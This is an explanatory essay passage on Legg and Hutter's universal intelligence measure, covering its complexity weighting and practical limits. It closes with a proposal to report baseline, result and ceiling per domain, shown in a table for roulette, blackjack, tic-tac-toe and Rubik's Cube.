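*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as performance over a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, always guessing one head succeeds half the time, and no policy does better.

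The total reward from any environment can't exceed 1. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, the sum adds up how well the agent does in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting more. In 2008, a commenter replying to the hill example suggested something similar as a neat way to define a class of landscapes.

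This sum deals well with domains where the agent's actions make no difference. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so even doing nothing is optimal. This environment adds the same amount to every agent's score, which cancels out when we compare agents. The same is true of any game of pure chance, so these domains don't lead to dividing zero by zero.

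Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. But the weights are extreme. If the shortest program for a chess environment has 1,000 bits and the shortest for a simple guessing game has 10, the guessing game counts 2⁹⁹⁰ times as much. An agent that plays chess perfectly could score below one that is slightly better at the guessing game.

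Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be among the most heavily weighted environments. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

No one can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case and there are infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and looks for an approximation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests reformulating the measure with a weighting that also accounts for programs' running time.

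An average over a short list of domains that someone cares about is more practical. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no weighting is neutral, since even equal weights for every possible landscape would make all searchers equal. The weights should therefore reflect where the agent will work. A single average also hides whether an agent is fairly good in every domain or excellent in one and useless in the rest.

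### What to report

The most useful report gives the baseline, the achieved result and the ceiling in each domain's own unit, along with the number of tries or the computing time the agent used. If, with the same resources, one agent does at least as well as another in every domain and better in some, it is the better agent for that set of domains. Otherwise the ranking depends on how much each domain matters, and it's better to show the results separately than to combine them.

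The table applies this to four games, using figures from earlier sections. Roulette appears twice because the room for skill depends on the gambler's goal. The last column gives the gap between baseline and ceiling in percentage points and, where the goal is a single success, in bits. Tic-tac-toe has more room for skill than the second roulette game in percentage points but less in bits, because bits measure how many times more likely success becomes.

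| Domain and goal | Outcomes counted | Baseline | Ceiling | Room for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette: best average result per unit staked | Money won or lost on a bet | Any bet: −2.7% | −2.7%, if the gambler must bet and can't predict the ball | None |
| Roulette: turn 100 units into 200 | Target reached or missed | One-unit bets on red: 0.45% succeed | Just under 50% | About 49 points, or 6.8 bits |
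| Blackjack with one pack: best average result per unit staked | Money won or lost on a hand | Beginner: −4.1% | +2.0% | 6.1 points |
| Tic-tac-toe: avoid losing as X to a perfect opponent, from the position with three empty squares | Win, draw or loss | Random moves: 33% drawn | 100% drawn | 67 points, or 1.6 bits |
| Rubik's Cube: solve it by turning, with no limit on turns | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable positions | Random reachable position: solved once in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | Always solved | Almost 100 points, or 65.2 bits |
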